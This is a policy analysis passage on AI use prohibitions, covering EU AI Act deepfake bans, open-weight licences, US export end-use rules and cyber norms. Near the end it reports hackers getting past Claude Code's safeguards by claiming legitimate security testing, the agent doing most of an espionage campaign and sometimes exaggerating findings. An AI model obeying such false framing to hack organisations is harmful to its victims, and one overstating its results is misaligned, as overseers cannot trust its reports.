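The same amendment added two bans to Article 5 that deal with general-purpose systems better than the older bans do. One covers realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not consented, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. The bans followed global outrage over nude images that Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, had made of people without their consent, according to Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that both took effect on December 2, 2026.

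A provider breaks the new bans by releasing either a system whose intended purpose is to make such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes it without significant technical modification and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system in order to make such material, so someone who gets a prohibited image by accident has not broken them.

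In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, governments argued over whether to define a weapon by its design purpose or by what it can do. The new bans use both tests, and they allow a provider to keep a dangerous capability if it has good safeguards. A regulator can test for capability by trying to make the system produce the banned material, without having to prove what the provider intended.

The test is harder to apply to open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards from downloaded weights. The law seems to judge such a model mainly as its developer published it. If removing the safeguards counts as a "significant technical modification", a developer whose original model reliably refused has complied, and the person who altered and used it has not. The amendment doesn't define "significant". When someone reports misuse, the developer must take corrective measures that are reasonable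 given how it released the system. For an open-source release, that may mean little more than improving the next version.

Article 5 applies to AI systems, and under the act a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A developer who publishes only weights may therefore not have placed a system on the market. The act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, but these duties do not prohibit particular uses.

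Enforcement is at an early stage. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce those separate duties on August 2, 2026, and sent model developers its first formal questions three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission and regulators in Britain and Ireland have opened formal investigations into AI-generated sexualised images such as Grok's.

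### Military use and exports

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems that organisations supply or use "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion depends on the purpose, not the user. It can cover a private contractor working for an intelligence agency, but the act applies to an army system that police borrow to watch a festival.

A general-purpose model sold to both banks and armies isn't exclusively military, so its provider must comply with the AI Act. But the army may use the model for military purposes that the act would otherwise forbid. A European police force that built a program like Lavender, as the Israeli officers described it, would probably break the act's ban on crime prediction. The guidelines mention building a profile of known terrorists or gangsters and applying it to other individuals. A European army could build the same program without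 breaking the act, though the law of armed conflict would still apply.

The act also does little to protect people outside the EU. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) notes that companies can still export systems that are illegal to use in the EU.

### Llama's ban on military use

Developers of open-weight models can attach a use prohibition to the model itself through its licence. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 under terms that barred its use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Anyone who downloaded the model had to accept those terms.

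On November 1, 2024, Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a tool called ChatBIT on Llama. According to the Japan Times (2024), six researchers from three institutions, two of which were under the army's leading research body, had described the tool in a paper that June. They adapted a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to gather and process intelligence and to support operational decisions. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* reports that they trained it further on about 100,000 military dialogues. The paper didn't establish that the army was using ChatBIT, and Llama 2 was already an old model by 2024.

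Meta said that military use violated its terms, but it could not withdraw a file that the researchers already had. It could in theory have sued, but a Chinese court would have been very unlikely to stop the army's own researchers. Pakistan Today's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* reports that William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters he didn't see how anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar".

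Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. It later extended this permission to close allies, and in 2025 to NATO and several more countries in Europe and Asia. Before the announcement, the clause against military use had mainly restrained companies such as Lockheed Martin, which have lawyers and a reputation to protect, but not the Chinese researchers. After these changes, the terms effectively banned military use only by countries Meta had not approved.

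### What newer licences prohibit

By 2025, several leading developers had stopped trying to forbid military use in their licences. The table compares some major releases.

| Model | Developer's country | Licence | Limits on military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | China | DeepSeek's own | Forbids it "in any way" |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | China | MIT | None |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | United States | Meta's own | Forbids it, apart from the governments Meta has approved |
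| Qwen3, April 2025 | China | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | China | Modified MIT | None, though very large businesses must display the model's name |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | United States | Apache 2.0 | None by name, though a short usage policy requires users to obey the law |

DeepSeek's licence for an earlier model banned military use. It also banned fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights, which resembles a rule in the EU's privacy law. A month after releasing that model, DeepSeek released a stronger one, R1, under the MIT licence. Like Apache 2.0, MIT is a standard software licence that allows almost any use. An army that builds a targeting program on R1 therefore doesn't violate the model's licence, though it may break the law.

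Developers have reasons to drop such clauses. GZERO Media's *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* notes that some advocates of open source don't consider Llama truly open because Meta restricts its use. Standard licences also save customers from working out whether, for example, software for a military hospital counts as "military". And a developer gives up little by dropping a clause it can't enforce. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes enforcement as a challenge for Meta.

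A use clause still gives a developer grounds to demand that a cloud company stop hosting the model for a forbidden purpose, and it deters contractors who expect audits. It works best against organisations that courts can compel to comply, so it is a poor way to restrain foreign armies.

### Where to attach the ban

The best argument for attaching a ban to the model is that a few developers supply very many users. If a developer trains a model to refuse a task, the refusal applies to every customer from the first day, and regulators can test it before anyone gets hurt. This works fairly well when the output itself is the harm, as with fake intimate images, but badly when the harm depends on context, because a model can't distinguish an employee's angry voice from a customer's. A model-level ban on recognising emotions would also take the software away from the autistic employee whom the exception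 protects.

The practical reason to ban a deployment is that whoever hosts the model sets access rules, keeps logs and can cut off a customer, as OpenAI can with its cloud-only models. But a host usually can't see what people do with the model's answers, and an army that hosts its own copy is unlikely to report its own violations.

A ban on the workflow applies where the harm happens. It can distinguish an employee from a customer, or a suspect from someone singled out only because of where they live. But enforcing it requires someone to find out how the software was used. In the EU, anyone who believes that a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a national authority, but people can't complain about software they don't know about. A call-centre worker, for example, may never learn that software rated her mood.

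The table applies the three approaches to three uses.

| Forbidden use | Rule on the model | Rule on the deployment | Rule on the workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making fake intimate images of a real person | Works until someone removes the safeguards | Host can block requests and close accounts | Reaches whoever made the image, but only afterwards |
| Judging employees' moods from their voices | Would also block lawful uses | Host may not know whose voice it is | Works if employees find out and complain |
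| Choosing people to attack because of whom they phone | Hard to separate from ordinary analysis of phone records | An army may be its own host | Works only if someone independent can inspect the records |

The 2026 amendment combines these approaches. It requires safeguards in the product, holds providers that keep control of their systems to a higher standard, and forbids deployers to use any system for the banned purpose. A ban on a military use could do the same, but it should focus mainly on the workflow, because targeting depends heavily on context. It should also require whoever runs the model to keep logs that an outside inspector can read. With open weights, that duty would fall on the army itself, since the developer has no logs to provide.

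## Military end-use rules in export control

Export officials dealt with general-purpose goods long before general-purpose AI models existed. A lathe can shape parts for bicycles or missiles, and a computer can forecast rain or simulate a warhead. Banning all sales of such goods to a rival country would also end harmless trade, so governments made some sales depend on the *end use*, meaning what the buyer will do with the item, and the *end user*, meaning who will finally have it.

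One American example is *§ 744.17 Restrictions on certain exports, reexports and transfers (in-country) of microprocessors*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. It restricts sales for military purposes of chips that perform at least five billion calculations a second. Modern phone chips are far faster than that, so the rule now covers ordinary hardware, and whether a sale is restricted depends more on the buyer's purpose than on the chip.

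### Use and user in the American rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the main American controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* bars anyone from sending certain items to China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua or Venezuela without a licence if they know that the items are "intended, entirely or in part" for a military end use or a military end user there. For Russia and Belarus, the rule covers every item subject to American export law. BIS reviews licence applications for China with a presumption of refusal.

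A *military end use* is building an item into military equipment, or using it in a way that "supports or contributes to" operating, maintaining, repairing, developing or producing such equipment. A *military end user* is a country's armed services, national guard, national police or government intelligence agencies, or anyone else whose work is intended to support military end uses.

The first definition is about equipment, so it is hard to apply to software like Lavender. A program that identifies houses for an officer to bomb isn't military equipment in the usual sense, and lawyers could argue about whether choosing a target "contributes to" operating the bomb. The second definition avoids that argument when the customer is an army, because it requires a licence even for administrative software, such as a program that schedules the army's dentists.

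The 2019 version of BIS's *§ 744.21* covered military end uses in China but not military end users. BIS added military end users for China in 2020.

### What the seller has to know

The regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true. BIS can infer that awareness when a seller consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A ban on AI uses could adopt this standard to cover a commander who deliberately avoids asking where a target list came from.

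BIS also publishes a list of warning signs, or "red flags". For example, the buyer won't explain what the product is for, the product doesn't suit the buyer's business, the buyer turns down routine installation and training, or the delivery address belongs to a freight company. A seller who notices a red flag has to look into it before shipping, but otherwise can generally rely on what the buyer says.

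BIS can also tell a single company by letter that particular shipments need a licence because the risk of military use is too high. After such an "is-informed" letter, the company needs a licence for those shipments regardless of what it believed about their use. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the government has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. The government doesn't publish the letters, and broader public rules often follow. In August 2022, for instance, a letter stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence, six weeks before BIS issued a general rule.

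### A server for two laboratories

Suppose an American company sells a server to a Chinese university. The military rule covers the server for China, but it doesn't need a licence for any other reason, and the university is not on any government list. The university has a climate laboratory that forecasts floods and a defence laboratory that designs missile fins.

| What happens | Licence needed? | Deciding fact | Who must know it |
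|---|---|---|---|
| The climate laboratory orders the server for itself | Probably not | Civilian use, unless the whole university is a military end user | The seller |
| The defence laboratory will use it one night a week | Yes | It helps develop a missile, and "in part" is enough | The seller, when it ships |
| The climate laboratory orders it for delivery to the defence laboratory, and the seller doesn't ask why | Probably | The seller ignored a red flag | The seller, whose knowledge BIS can infer |
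| The university's charter makes weapons research one of its main purposes | Probably, whichever laboratory gets the server | The university itself supports military end uses | The seller |
| BIS sends the seller a letter about the university | Yes | The letter | BIS, which only has to judge the risk |
| A year later, the climate laboratory lends the server to the defence laboratory | Yes, but the university needs it | A change of use within China counts as a new transfer | The university |

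The charter case is the hardest to judge because the rule doesn't specify how much military work makes a university a military end user. A sales manager may have to decide whether an institution with 30,000 students and hundreds of laboratories qualifies.

The loan a year later is the hardest to control. The seller has done nothing wrong if it had no reason to expect the loan, and no American court can easily reach the university. BIS could put the university on a list and block its future purchases, but the defence laboratory would still have the server. A change of use is even easier with a general-purpose model, because staff only have to type a different request and don't have to move any equipment.

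### Military intelligence and the European catch-all

A stricter American rule applies to military intelligence agencies. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* covers every item subject to American export law, including ordinary goods such as office chairs. It names some of the agencies, such as Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. Since 2021, BIS has also restricted what Americans may do for these agencies, even if they export nothing.

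The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods has a "catch-all" clause, so called because it covers goods that appear on no control list.

| | US military rule | US military-intelligence rule | EU catch-all clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | Listed items for China, all items for Russia and Belarus | All items | Dual-use goods on no control list |
| Countries | Seven | Six, plus those under the strictest US embargoes | Those under an arms embargo |
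| Would an army's payroll computer count? | Yes, if the goods are covered | Yes, for military intelligence | No, because the clause concerns use |
| A seller who knows of a covered use | Must get a licence | Must get a licence | Must tell the national authority, which decides |

The EU clause also covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, in any country. Its definition of military use is narrower than the American one, but it includes building goods into weapons and using test or analytical equipment to develop them, so it might cover the server in the missile laboratory. It is doubtful whether the military part of the clause applies to China, because the EU's arms embargo on China is a political declaration from 1989 and may not count as an embargo under the regulation.

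### Supercomputers, weights and training

In October 2022, BIS used the end-use method to restrict China's access to computing power. A seller needed a licence if it knew that its goods would go into a Chinese supercomputer, which BIS defined as a system able to do 100 quadrillion high-precision calculations a second within about 1,200 cubic metres. The definition covers any such system whatever its use, including one that forecasts typhoons. The same rules also required a licence for the most powerful AI chips, regardless of what the buyer meant to do with them.

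In January 2025, the Biden administration extended the controls to AI models with its "AI Diffusion Rule". The rule created a category, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 calculations. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew the rule only in November 2026, when it removed the category, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

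The guidance issued with the May 2025 announcement returned to end use. BIS warned that a company might need a licence to supply chips if it knew that the buyer would use them to train an AI model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This test works for a model that someone builds to design nerve agents, but much less well for a general-purpose model, which has no particular end use during training. If a Chinese company trains a chatbot on rented chips and an intelligence bureau starts using it two years later, there may have been no such plan for the seller to know about when it supplied the chips.

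These rules mostly do not apply to published open weights. Under section 734.7 of the regulations, software and technology that anyone can obtain freely are not subject to American export law, and the end-use rules cover only items subject to that law. An American developer may therefore post a model online even if it is sure that Chinese officers will download it. If the researchers who built ChatBIT on Llama 2 had needed Meta to send them the weights privately, the military end-use rule might have applied. An American engineer who adapted an open model for China's military intelligence would still need a licence, because the 2021 restriction covers the engineer's help.

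### The letter that withdrew two models

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that Fable was a limited version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public that week. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts that Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

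The government was apparently worried about a way around Fable's safeguards that would help users attack software. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which other public models could also do. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

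The letter relied partly on the military-intelligence rule. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) reports that it cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. But that rule covers a short list of countries, while the letter applied equally to Canadian civilians and Russian military officers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The letter's other basis was a power to set interim controls on emerging technology.

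It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely on someone else's server generally wasn't an export, provided the user didn't receive the code. A Fable user in Toronto receives answers but not the model's weights. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

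The government's best reply would be that a rival can extract much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to an enormous number of questions. The Harvard article calls this reply unconvincing because people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations don't treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

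The article also discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that a single answer from an AI model could count as controlled technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled item. This would be much closer to a use prohibition. It would cover instructions for a missile guidance system but not help with holiday plans, although Anthropic would have to recognise controlled answers before sending them.

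One customer sued over the restrictions, but the government lifted them before any court ruled. On June 26, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the restriction on Mythos. According to DW, he lifted the restrictions on both models after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, but he kept the right to reimpose them. Both models were available again on July 1.

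The letter began with a concern about military intelligence, but Anthropic had no quick way to tell its users apart, so it could comply only by withdrawing the models. The restrictions were first relaxed for a list of approved names.

### Chip rules based on headquarters

The United States still requires a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing applications case by case for chips around the level of Nvidia's H200, provided, among other conditions, that the buyers would not use them for military purposes. But Chinese companies could rent such chips in other countries without a licence.

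In November 2026, BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that controls the physical chips and so avoids the argument over whether remote access is an export. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. If a data centre takes on such customers later, it needs a licence itself. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that BIS has narrowed but not fully reversed its old position on cloud computing.

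"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS adds together data centres that operate as one, which should stop a company from avoiding the limit by splitting a large training run among several buildings.

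The rule depends far more on where a customer is headquartered than on how it uses the chips. A Chinese drug company that rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to study proteins exceeds the limit, while a German arms manufacturer that rents them to design a missile doesn't. The only real test of use is an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos for a social media feed. This exemption may be hard to enforce, since a customer could run a recommender by day and train a language model on the same chips at night.

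The limit also works better for controlling training than use. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b can run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so an army unit could use it to rank targets while staying hundreds of times below the limit.

### Checks, diversion and the turn to lists

BIS can send officers to check whether a buyer is using an item as promised, but it has few of them. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found in 2023 that one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. In China, the commerce ministry has to arrange each visit. Even a successful visit proves little about how a computer is used, because an officer can't tell by looking at servers what the buyer has trained on them.

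There is strong evidence of diversion, though nobody knows its scale. The same think tank estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is about a million chips. BIS now also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers especially prone to diversion. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports that some chips from $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed may have gone to China.

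As use became harder to check, BIS relied more on lists of named organisations. Its Entity List identifies organisations that need a licence for some or all American goods. In December 2020 it added a separate Military End-User List, which initially named 58 Chinese and 45 Russian organisations. A clerk can search a list in seconds, but investigating a university's laboratories might take weeks. It is also easier to prove that a seller shipped to a listed organisation than to prove that it knew about a missile project.

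Lists of restricted buyers have gaps. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warns that its Military End-User List isn't exhaustive, so a seller still has to investigate buyers that don't appear on it. BIS listed the Chinese server maker Inspur in March 2023 but took two years to add six of its subsidiaries. In 2025, BIS issued a rule covering any company at least half owned by listed entities, but suspended it within weeks. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until January 10, 2027.

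A listed buyer can also use another name. China's National University of Defense Technology has been on the Entity List since 2015, because the US government believed the university's supercomputers supported nuclear weapons work. In July 2025 the American software company Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales of chip-design tools to the university under an alias. Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew who the customer was. The list made the sales illegal, but prosecutors still needed evidence of what people knew.

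Lists have also made inspections easier, so lists and use tests work better together than either does alone. In October 2022, BIS began to put companies on a warning list if their government blocked a check for 60 days, and to move them to the Entity List after 60 more. The Chinese ministry then allowed more visits, and in August 2023 BIS took 27 Chinese organisations off the warning list.

### China's objection and China's own lists

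The Chinese government calls the American controls discriminatory and an abuse of national security. It complained to the World Trade Organization about the chip rules in December 2022. A year earlier, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution drafted by China that criticised undue restrictions on technology for peaceful purposes.

The objection is partly right. The military rule would not require a licence to sell the server to a British university with the same two laboratories. American officials reply that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" deliberately gives its army access to civilian technology, so a civilian buyer's promise is less reliable there. That is a good reason to ask a Chinese university more questions, but a weaker one to restrict a drug company whatever it does. However, BIS reviews data-centre applications case by case and could approve the drug company's.

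China uses the same methods. Its 2020 export control law has a catch-all clause for sellers who know, or should know, that unlisted goods may endanger national security. Since December 2024, China has banned exports of dual-use goods to American military users or for military purposes. In October 2025, it announced that it would decide case by case whether to allow exports of some rare earths for research on AI with potential military uses, but suspended that rule a month later as part of a trade truce.

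China also put 16 American organisations on its export control list in April 2025. In November 2026 it suspended those restrictions for two more months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). BIS extended its own suspension of the ownership rule for almost exactly the same period. Governments can bargain over lists in negotiations because they can suspend restrictions on 16 named organisations without redefining "military".

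### What a ban on AI uses can take from export law

A list of forbidden customers works only when a government is restraining someone else. If the United States and China agreed not to let AI choose human targets, the agreement would have to bind their own armies. Neither could comply by refusing to supply itself, so they would have to define the prohibited use.

Drafters of AI rules could still borrow the broad standard of knowledge, the words "entirely or in part", and the principle that a change of use counts as a new event. If an army had a model for answering staff questions about leave and let its targeting staff use it one night a week, it would then need the same authorisation as if it had bought the model for targeting.

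Governments could also list systems instead of customers. Each government could name the networks that carry its orders to fire and keep general-purpose models off them. An inspector could check whether a model is connected to a named network more easily than they could check an officer's purpose, but a government could leave a network off its list.

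## Cyber operations against nuclear command and critical infrastructure

Most of the prohibitions described so far restrict what people do with their own weapons and software. A government might also want protection from another government's AI, for example through a ban on AI-enabled attacks against the systems that command nuclear weapons or supply power and water. Governments don't seem to have agreed on such a rule yet, but two texts from 2015 address hacking. A UN norm defines prohibited hacking mainly by the damage it does, and a pledge by the American and Chinese presidents defines it by its purpose.

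### The UN norm on critical infrastructure

Experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on 11 voluntary norms in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Under one norm, a state should not "conduct or knowingly support" online activity that "intentionally damages" critical infrastructure or "otherwise impairs" its use to provide services to the public. Critical infrastructure means systems that a society depends on, such as power grids. The United States apparently proposed the norm, according to Just Security, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* counts it as an American negotiating success.

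The norm applies only to activity contrary to a state's "obligations under international law", so it forbids only what is already illegal. The report's summary leaves out this condition, which makes the norm sound stricter than it is. In a war, a power station that supplies a military base can be a lawful target, and the norm might allow an army to shut it down with a cyberattack.

It is also unclear whether "intentionally" applies to impairment as well as damage. In 2017, Russian hackers attacked Ukraine with a program called NotPetya, which spread to the Danish shipping company Maersk and stopped work at ports in several countries. If the norm requires intent for both, it covers the harm in Ukraine but perhaps not the disruption at the ports.

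The norm against damaging critical infrastructure does not clearly cover nuclear command. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) gives mostly civilian examples, such as energy, water, health care and elections. Each government decides which of its infrastructure is critical, so it could include its nuclear command network. The norm would then cover intentional damage to that network, but perhaps not a temporary blackout, because its wording on impairment refers to services to the public.

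A UN working group adopted its report on July 11, 2025, and set up a permanent body to continue the talks, according to CADE's *OEWG 2021-2025 adopts its Final Report*. The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) restates the norm without strengthening it. It notes that large language models have made malicious online activity easier, but adds no rule about them. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* reports that American diplomats raised the problem of malware that a potential enemy installs in infrastructure beforehand, but could not get consensus to mention it.

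### The Obama–Xi pledge

On September 25, 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (White House, *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States*, 2015). Chinese hackers would break this pledge if they stole a jet engine design for an airliner manufacturer but not if they stole it for the air force, even though the same file could serve both.

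Obama and Xi described the pledge differently. In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama speaks of theft "for commercial advantage", while Xi, through an interpreter, rules out online theft of intellectual property without mentioning a purpose. Taken literally, Xi's version would also prohibit an air force from stealing jet engine designs.

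The Cipher Brief's *The U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* argues that distinguishing between companies and the state makes little sense to Chinese leaders, because the state controls the most important parts of China's economy. Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat* adds that the pledge might not cover attacks on defence contractors or on manufacturers of technology with both civilian and military uses.

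The evidence on compliance with the pledge is mixed. The security company FireEye counted 60 network break-ins in February 2013 by the Chinese groups it tracked, and fewer than ten in May 2016. Lawfare treats such private data as useful proof of good faith and an incentive to keep complying. But the decline began before the pledge. Segal and Laskai suggest that China was reorganising its military hackers at the time and moving the work to more skilled civilian spies, who are harder to detect.

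By 2017 security companies were reporting new attacks. That November, American prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese security firm with hacking Siemens and two other companies for commercial advantage. A year later Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement but that the number of attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015, the South China Morning Post reported.

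China's pledge probably helped for a while. It forbids theft but doesn't mention break-ins, so counting break-ins without knowing their purpose can't establish whether China kept it. For example, Fortune (2016) reports that FireEye found hackers had installed "back doors" in at least two American companies that year, but FireEye had no evidence that they had taken any data.

### Spying and preparing an attack

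Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, has been breaking into American infrastructure since mid-2021. In February 2024, American agencies and their partners reported that it had entered communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some on Guam, a Pacific island with large US military bases. The agencies had "high confidence" that the group was preparing to disrupt services. According to *US and International Partners Publish Cybersecurity Advisory* (2024), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Chinese hackers had shifted from a focus on spying toward preparing to disrupt services.

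The agencies inferred this partly from the choice of victims. Their advisory, posted by the Australian Cyber Security Centre as *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, calls the pattern "not consistent with traditional cyber espionage". A water utility, for example, has few secrets that a foreign government would want. Still, *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) describes Volt Typhoon as both espionage and preparation for disruption, and notes that Microsoft had only "medium confidence" about its purpose in 2023. The Chinese government has called the story American disinformation.

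The Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon is still active. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* that the group built another hacking network after an American crackdown. Kapko (2026) reports in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* that it has reached hundreds of infrastructure networks. Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue in *The Cyber Gap* that China's hacking gives it leverage in peacetime as well as a weapon in war, so access can be useful even if China never uses it to damage anything.

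Neither 2015 text clearly forbids hackers from keeping access to a water company's computers for three years without changing anything, because they have not damaged or impaired a service or stolen trade secrets for a competitor. A ban on "attacks" would apply only once they disrupted the water supply. Banning "intrusion" would cover them from the first day, but it would also forbid ordinary spying, which every major power does. A ban on installing malware would miss much of what Volt Typhoon does, because the group prefers to use software already on its victims' computers.

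Drafters could instead limit the prohibition to a utility's control systems, which open valves and switch circuits, and leave out its office computers, which hold emails and invoices. Foreign spies have little to learn from a valve controller except how to operate it, so their presence there would be good evidence that they were preparing an attack. But the rule would not cover the office network, where the agencies found Volt Typhoon in a position to move into control systems. It would also constrain the United States. The New York Times reported in 2019 that American hackers had placed code inside Russia's power grid.

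### Nuclear and conventional command share equipment

*Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), by James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, examines how nuclear and conventional forces depend on the same equipment. American satellites that warn of a nuclear attack also detect conventional missiles and help intercept them, and some communications satellites carry orders to both nuclear and conventional forces. In a war over Taiwan, China might disable a warning satellite to get its conventional missiles past American defences. American commanders could conclude that China was preparing a nuclear strike. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy expressly allowed for a nuclear response to attacks on warning and command systems.

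China has the same problem. Its Rocket Force operates nuclear and conventional missiles, including one type that can carry either kind of warhead, and outsiders don't know how far their command networks overlap. An American operation against the conventional missiles could look to Beijing like an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

A ban must therefore define where nuclear command ends. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes a US command system that includes facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people, and relies on ground, airborne, maritime, space and cyber systems. Read broadly, this description covers much of the US military. A narrower definition might include only the links that carry launch orders, which would leave out the warning satellite in Acton's example.

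A ban would work better if it defined the target by function, protecting any system that carries nuclear attack warnings or nuclear orders, whatever else it does. Governments could abuse this protection by adding a nuclear message service to every military satellite they own. To discourage this, the ban could protect shared satellites only against disruption, and give full protection, including against spying, only to systems that do nothing but nuclear work. Governments would then have a reason to keep nuclear and non-nuclear work on separate systems.

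### Whose infrastructure is critical

The United States recognises 16 critical sectors, including the defence industry and commercial facilities such as casinos and stadiums. China's 2021 regulation names energy, transport, water, finance, the defence industry and several other fields. A 2022 EU directive lists 11 sectors, including space and food production but not arms manufacturing. If each country's own definition applied, hacking into a missile factory would count as a breach of critical infrastructure in the United States but might not in France.

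The UN reports let each government decide which of its infrastructure is critical. According to Digital Watch, Russia opposed naming sectors such as health care, energy and finance in the 2025 negotiations, and the final text has no such list. Leaving the choice to governments suits a voluntary norm, but under a binding ban each government would decide what its rivals may not target, and it could designate all of its infrastructure as critical.

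Two governments could instead agree on a short list of facilities that neither may attack. Under a 1988 agreement, India and Pakistan may not attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every January. An American and Chinese list could begin with hospitals, drinking water systems and civilian nuclear power plants. The list would only need to name types of facility, since addresses might help a third country choose targets.

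### What "AI-enabled" covers

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it identified as Chinese state hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. The hackers had told the model that it was doing legitimate security testing. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important points in each operation.

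Some security specialists doubted this. Dan Tentler, the founder of a security firm, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. Others complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let defenders check its account. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented passwords, which people then had to check. There is much less reason to doubt that AI can do such work since agents broke into real companies in 2026, but the 80 to 90 percent figure is still hard to interpret.

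It is hard to decide what to count when measuring AI's share of a cyber operation. If AI takes 995 of 1,000 actions, its share is 99.5 percent, but the five taken by humans may include choosing the victim and deciding to steal the data, which matter more than all the rest. If a ban set its threshold by counting actions, hackers could also stay below it by approving more of them by hand.

A hacker might use AI only to correct the grammar in a deceptive email. If a ban on "AI-enabled" attacks covers that, it covers nearly every operation, because hackers use ordinary office software with AI features. If it doesn't, it permits an attack that could do just as much harm, such as cutting off a hospital's power.

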